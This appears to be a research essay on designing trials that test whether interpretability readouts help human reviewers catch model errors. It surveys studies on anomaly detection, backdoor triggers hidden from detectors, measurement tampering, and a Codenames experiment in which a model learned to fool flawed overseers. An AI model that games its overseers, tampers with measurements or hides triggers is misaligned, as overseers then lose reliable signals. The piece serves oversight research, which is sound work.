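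A company that learns how its forecasts turned out can measure all this without a theory of trust. It can run the assistant with and without access to the forecaster's internals, and count how many of the assistant's verdicts and the reviewer's final decisions are right in each case. Suppose the assistant is right on 400 of the 500 flagged forecasts, and the reviewer overrules it 60 times, correctly in 25 cases and wrongly in 35. That leaves 390 right, 10 fewer than the assistant alone. With stakes this low, the company should let the assistant decide and give the reviewer a different job.

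That job could be to find information the assistant doesn't have, for instance by phoning the depot about a reported shortage of drivers. If the company never learns the outcomes, it can't count the assistant's mistakes, so such checks matter much more.

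## Experiments that would show the oversight working

The parcel company could run the missing trial itself, because it learns within days which forecasts were wrong. It would assign reviewers at random to four groups and give every group the same forecasts to check. The groups would see:

1. the order page and the forecast alone
2. the same page with black-box aids, namely the model's stated confidence, its answers when asked again, the past error rate for similar forecasts and a chance to ask follow-up questions
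3. the black-box aids and a real readout of the activations behind the forecast, such as a probe's score with a description in words
4. the black-box aids and a placebo readout, which looks like a real one but comes from another forecast

Reviewers who have worked in a depot may learn more from a readout, so the company should divide them evenly among the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends balancing groups by expertise and familiarity with AI, and setting in advance the rules for excluding participants.

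### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the forecast-alone group with the black-box group measures how much the company can gain without looking inside the model. The company should make the black-box aids as good as it can, since weak ones would make the readout look more useful than it is.

Comparing the real-readout group with the black-box group measures the whole effect of adding a readout, but some of that effect may have nothing to do with the readout's content. People may look longer at a case when they have more to read, or try harder because they expect help. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) found that participants did better with a fake AI system even after researchers told them to expect little from it. The placebo group has as much to read and as much reason to expect help, so if the real-readout group does better than the placebo group, it must be because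 its readout is about the right forecast.

An experiment on AI agents in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) shows why the placebo matters. It tested warnings about software tools that fail without reporting an error. Two models each attempted 57 tasks. When the warning was attached to the suspect results, their completion rate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than with no warning. When the same warning was attached to a later, normal result as a placebo, the rate was 2 to 9 points higher than with no warning. The correctly placed warning beat the placebo by only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 6.1. Warning the models about every result worked best, so they may only have needed a reminder to be careful.

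Choosing a placebo readout is hard. If a forecast for a parcel in Leeds comes with a description of a depot in Cardiff, the reviewer will notice and ignore it. If the placebo comes from another parcel at the same depot on the same day, details such as a driver shortage may be true of both parcels, and the comparison will then understate the benefit of real readouts. The company could swap readouts between depots of similar size and remove place names from both the real and placebo readouts. Afterwards, it should ask reviewers whether they thought their readouts were real.

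Comparing the real readout with a placebo can also mislead. If the real readout beats the placebo but not the black-box aids, the most likely explanation is that the placebo's wrong readouts did harm. In that case, the company has no reason to buy the real ones.

### Measuring errors, false alarms and time

Suppose each group checks the 500 forecasts in which the model had least confidence, of which 200 are wrong. These results are invented:

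| Group | Wrong forecasts caught (of 200) | Right forecasts rejected (of 300) | Minutes per forecast | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 100 | 45 | 4 | 20 |
| Black-box aids | 120 | 36 | 5 | 21 |
| Aids and placebo | 124 | 48 | 7 | 28 |
| Aids and real readout | 140 | 36 | 7 | 25 |

Reviewers catch 20 more errors with the real readout than with the black-box aids alone, and the placebo accounts for four of those. But using the readout takes 1,000 extra minutes, or 50 for each extra error caught. In that time, reviewers with only the black-box aids could check another 200 forecasts. If 30% of those were wrong, reviewers would catch 36 errors and wrongly reject about 17 right forecasts, for a net gain of 19. The readout's net gain is 20, so using it is only slightly better than checking more forecasts without it.

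Barez and colleagues give two formulas for the benefit of an explanation:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without)

debugging utility = P(error fixed, with explanation) − P(error fixed, without)

The "correct prediction" in the first formula is a person's guess about what the model will do on a new input. To measure it, the company would have to hide some forecasts and ask reviewers to guess them. Debugging utility is closer to what the company needs. Rejecting a wrong parcel forecast fixes it, so debugging utility here is the rise in the share of errors caught. In the table, it is 0.10 compared with the black-box aids and 0.08 compared with the placebo. The formula doesn't count correct forecasts that reviewers reject, so a reviewer who rejected everything would fix every error. The company must therefore also report how many correct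 forecasts each group rejected.

Some other measures depend on how many wrong forecasts the researchers include in a trial. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The black-box group in the table accepts 80 wrong forecasts and 264 right ones, so its false trust is 23%. On ordinary forecasts, of which 10% are wrong, the same reviewers' false trust would be about 5%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. This group's over-reliance is 40% at either error rate, so the company should use over-reliance to compare trials.

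Reviewers should also state how likely they think each forecast is to be wrong, so that the company can check their calibration. If the readout makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate, it is persuasive without improving their judgment. An "I cannot determine" option, like the one in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, would keep guesses from being counted as errors caught.

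### How many forecasts the trial needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of wrong forecasts needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, this is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 wrong forecasts per group. At a 10% error rate, each group would have to check about 3,500 ordinary forecasts to encounter that many errors. Halving the difference to five points raises the requirement to about 1,470 wrong forecasts per group.

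Oversampling errors reduces the number of checks needed. If the company samples from the low-confidence forecasts, 40% of which are wrong, 880 checks per group would be enough. It should not use the probe to pick these cases, because even the forecast-alone group would then benefit from the model's internals. It should also add some forecasts that the model made confidently, since those include the errors that can't be found from stated confidence.

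People may become more suspicious when they see many errors, so a trial in which 40% of forecasts are wrong may not predict how they behave when 10% are wrong. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, controlled for this by showing every participant an AI that was right exactly 80% of the time. The parcel company has the easier option of running the trial at the error rate its reviewer will see on the job, because the reviewer normally checks suspicious forecasts anyway.

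The figure of 350 assumes that the judgements are independent, as if a different person made each one. In practice, a reviewer who is careful with one forecast tends to be careful with the others. If each reviewer judges m wrong forecasts, and a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between reviewers, the company has to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 35 wrong forecasts each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.7. Each group then needs about 950 judgements of wrong forecasts, which takes 27 reviewers. Each reviewer does roughly 90 checks in total, which takes about a day.

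If each reviewer worked under all four conditions, switching from one forecast to the next, the experiment would need fewer reviewers because differences in ability would cancel out. But people carry habits over from one condition to another. A reviewer who has seen ten useful readouts may judge the eleventh forecast differently even without one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that switching by case gives biased results when people come to trust an algorithm too much, tire of its alerts or gradually learn when to believe it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials reviewed in the paper dealt with repeated exposure.

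The proposed design gives some reviewers the readout throughout, withholds it from others throughout, and has the rest gain or lose it at staggered dates. This separates four effects. Reviewers who have never had the readout might, for example, catch 60% of errors in week ten.

| Effect | Group compared with reviewers who never had the readout | Errors caught | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
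| Immediate | First given the readout this week | 70% | +10 |
| Global | Had it every week | 66% | +6 |
| Skilling | Had it until this week, then lost it | 57% | −3 |

The fourth, habituation, is the global effect minus the immediate effect, or −4 points here. A one-day trial would have shown the ten-point gain but not the decline. In this invented case, the company would also have made its reviewers worse at working without the readout.

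### Predictions that nobody can check yet

Researchers can wait to see whether a borrower repays a loan, but by then the bank may have replaced the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a successful trial supports only the combination of model, people and workflow it tested. Researchers would need further evidence to extend the result to the new model.

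Another approach uses questions that experts can already answer. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and when they think they have succeeded, the experts mark the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. If the non-experts' method worked, researchers have some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can answer. For the parcel company, depot managers could serve as the experts on whether a parcel would have arrived sooner by another route.

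In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants talked to a 52-billion-parameter model about specialised exam questions, or about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
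|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On the exam questions, access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. The results come from four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each task. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers could never do with unanswerable questions. Recchia and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion when they reanalyzed the exam questions. Participants could only talk to the model, and Bowman and colleagues thought that interpretability might extract more information from it. Adding real and placebo readouts to their design would test that.

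Researchers can also create the fault themselves. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol in which researchers establish the answer independently, keep a verified copy, introduce one known error and see who finds it. This works for testing reviewers, but for a test of readouts the fault has to be in the model. If someone changed a forecast from "late" to "on time" after the model had made it, the activations would still correspond to "late", and a readout could expose the change too easily.

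The "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob, meet this requirement. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used new versions of them to test detectors that learn what normal activations look like and flag anything unusual. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* had earlier reported an average AUROC of 0.95, but every faulty answer in those tests came with the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 32 names, with no overlap between those used to train the detectors and those used to test them. They also trained the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones.

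Johnston and colleagues' best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked on every task. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for every non-arithmetic task, and many were close to chance. Detectors did somewhat better when also trained on unlabelled examples collected during use. They compare this to a low-stakes setting, where people can tolerate a fault a few times before they learn to catch it.

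### Redwood's tests for measurement tampering

A company that scores delivery forecasts by the driver's "delivered" scan is relying on a proxy that can be wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, presents four datasets built around this kind of failure. Each example has several measurements of one outcome. In a trusted set of easy examples, the measurements always match the truth. In an untrusted set, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome was a failure. The detector is not given the true outcomes for the untrusted set, and is scored by its AUROC for telling real successes from fake ones.

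One set is a SmartVault written in Python. A program puts a diamond in a list, and a "robber" and a "protector" run code that may remove it. The measurements are the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and the protector's code has fixed the other two measurements. Another set contains programs that pass their tests but are wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one, and the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The remaining sets contain edited texts and stories about an AI that may fake its profits.

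The most successful method on the stories and texts uses cases where measurements disagree. A rock that passes the hardness test but not the shine test is evidence of a failed attempt at tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, hoping it would also recognise successful tampering, where all the measurements agree. A parcel company could do the same with parcels that were scanned as delivered when the van's recorded location was not the delivery address.

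On the vault, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers. According to the text, none did, but according to a summary table, all four did. On the stories and texts, the probe for failed tampering beat the baselines but did much worse than that detector. On the programs, no method closed much of the gap to the detector, and the simple baselines did better than the probes.

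Nobody appears to have published later scores on these four sets, so the question is roughly as open as it was in 2023. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood researchers say they expect this problem to be easier than the general one of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Detectors have improved on the related task of finding secret triggers planted in language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights and measure how its loss changes on a new input and on trusted ones. If the model processes the new input in the same way as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. The method detected the triggers with an AUROC of at least 0.98, including in models trained to hide them from detectors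 that read activations. However, a secret trigger is a much more distinct fault than a misleading scan, and they did not test the method on Redwood's sets.

These studies tested detectors without human reviewers. To use such a model in the four-group trial, the company would show reviewers the model's outputs and see whether a real readout helped them reject the fake successes.

### Several rounds of retraining

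If reviewers' verdicts are used to train the model, the model will change, and a benefit seen in the first round of training may disappear by the fifth. The trial therefore has to continue through repeated retraining.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* uses simulated overseers to show how oversight could fail. A Llama 2 model learned to give clues in a version of the word game Codenames, where a clue should lead a partner to the good words and away from four bad ones. Some overseers had a built-in flaw, and in some runs the model earned extra reward for fooling them.

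| Overseer | Extra reward for fooling it | Overseer's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every word | Makes no difference | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Ignores two of the bad words | No | 4.22 | 2.78 |
| Ignores two of the bad words | Yes | 4.00 | 1.73 |

With a flawed overseer, the true score levelled off during training while the overseer's score kept rising. When the model also earned a reward for deception, the true score rose at first and then fell. Someone who watched only the overseer's score would have seen steady progress. Adding a second model to point out bad words fully made up for the careless overseer's mistakes, and the true score reached 2.95, or 2.87 with the reward for deception. The second model did not help an overseer who noticed the bad words but gave some of them too little weight.

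The parcel company could make a copy of the forecaster for each of the four groups and retrain it on that group's verdicts. A fifth copy would be retrained on arrival times. After each round, all five would forecast the same new parcels, and nobody would act on the forecasts before the parcels arrived. The company would track how often reviewers approved each copy's forecasts and how often the forecasts were right. If a copy's approval rate rose while its accuracy stayed flat, that would show it was learning the reviewers' weaknesses. Since training can also teach a model to evade a readout, the company should keep a second readout that no reviewer sees.

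Accuracy is easy to measure here. Detecting a rise from 90% to 91% takes about 13,500 forecasts per copy, which is less than two weeks of parcels. Training takes more resources. With only one copy per group, the company couldn't separate the effect of the verdicts from random variation between training runs, so it would need several copies, perhaps five. Training five copies for each of the five sources of training data, over four rounds, would take 100 runs. The company would probably do this with a small model first.

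### Results to fix in advance

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be open to disproof, hold up when others repeat the work and predict something new. The claim that reading a model's internal knowledge helps oversight should meet the same standard, so researchers should write down before the trial which results would count against it.

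The four groups alone cannot distinguish between all four views. To find out whether reviewers need the model's knowledge or only a warning, the company would also have to compare reviewers who see only a probe's score with reviewers who see the score and a description. To test whether people can learn from the model (the skilling effect), it would take away the readouts and ask reviewers to forecast new parcels themselves. The placebo group would serve as the control that the grandmasters' study lacked.

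| View | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers should know what the model knows | Real descriptions beat the score alone, the black-box aids and the placebo, including in sandwiching tests, and the gain survives retraining | Descriptions do no better than placebos, or the gain disappears as the model changes |
| People should learn from the model and predict themselves | After losing the readout, people who had real ones forecast better than people who had placebos, and nearly as well as the model | They forecast no better, or their extra mistakes cost more than understanding is worth |
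| Internal signals should serve only as warnings | The score finds errors that the black-box aids miss, and descriptions add nothing further | The black-box aids find the same errors for less, or descriptions add a lot |
| Outcomes and questioning are enough | The trial rules out any gain from readouts large enough to pay for them | Reviewers with real readouts catch clearly more errors at an acceptable cost |

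Testing the last view requires a larger trial than testing the others, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. If two groups of 350 wrong forecasts gave identical results, the 95% interval would still include a gain of about seven points. Ruling out gains above five points would take about 740 forecasts per group, before adjusting for reviewers who judge more than one. The company should therefore decide before the trial what is the largest gain it would ignore.

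A mixed result is quite possible. Readouts might help only on the island's parcels, or help new reviewers but slow down experienced ones. The company should name in advance the few subgroups it cares about, since searching through dozens would almost certainly turn up a difference by chance.

### The parts that researchers have already run

In a study of errors on cybersecurity questions, Li and colleagues compared black-box aids with a readout, without human participants. Their method is a good example for the full trial to follow. They fixed the analysis in advance and required their combined black-box predictor to do about as well as each of its parts, so that the readout would not be compared with a weak baseline. They also set a stricter test, requiring the gain in AUROC to be clearly above 0.02. Of their four results, only Llama's on multiple-choice questions passed this test.

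*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest human test of real against degraded explanations. The researchers showed 200 people graphs with highlighted sections and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. Depending on the group, the highlights overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the section the AI used. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than guessing. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked how accurately they predicted only when the highlights were fully correct, so the parcel company should not judge a readout by how useful reviewers say it is.

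That experiment measured how useful explanations were. Its participants were not looking for errors, and the highlights did not come from a network's activations. Sandwiching experiments have so far used conversation but no readouts. Tests on models with known faults have evaluated detectors but have not included reviewers. The Codenames experiment used retraining with simulated overseers.
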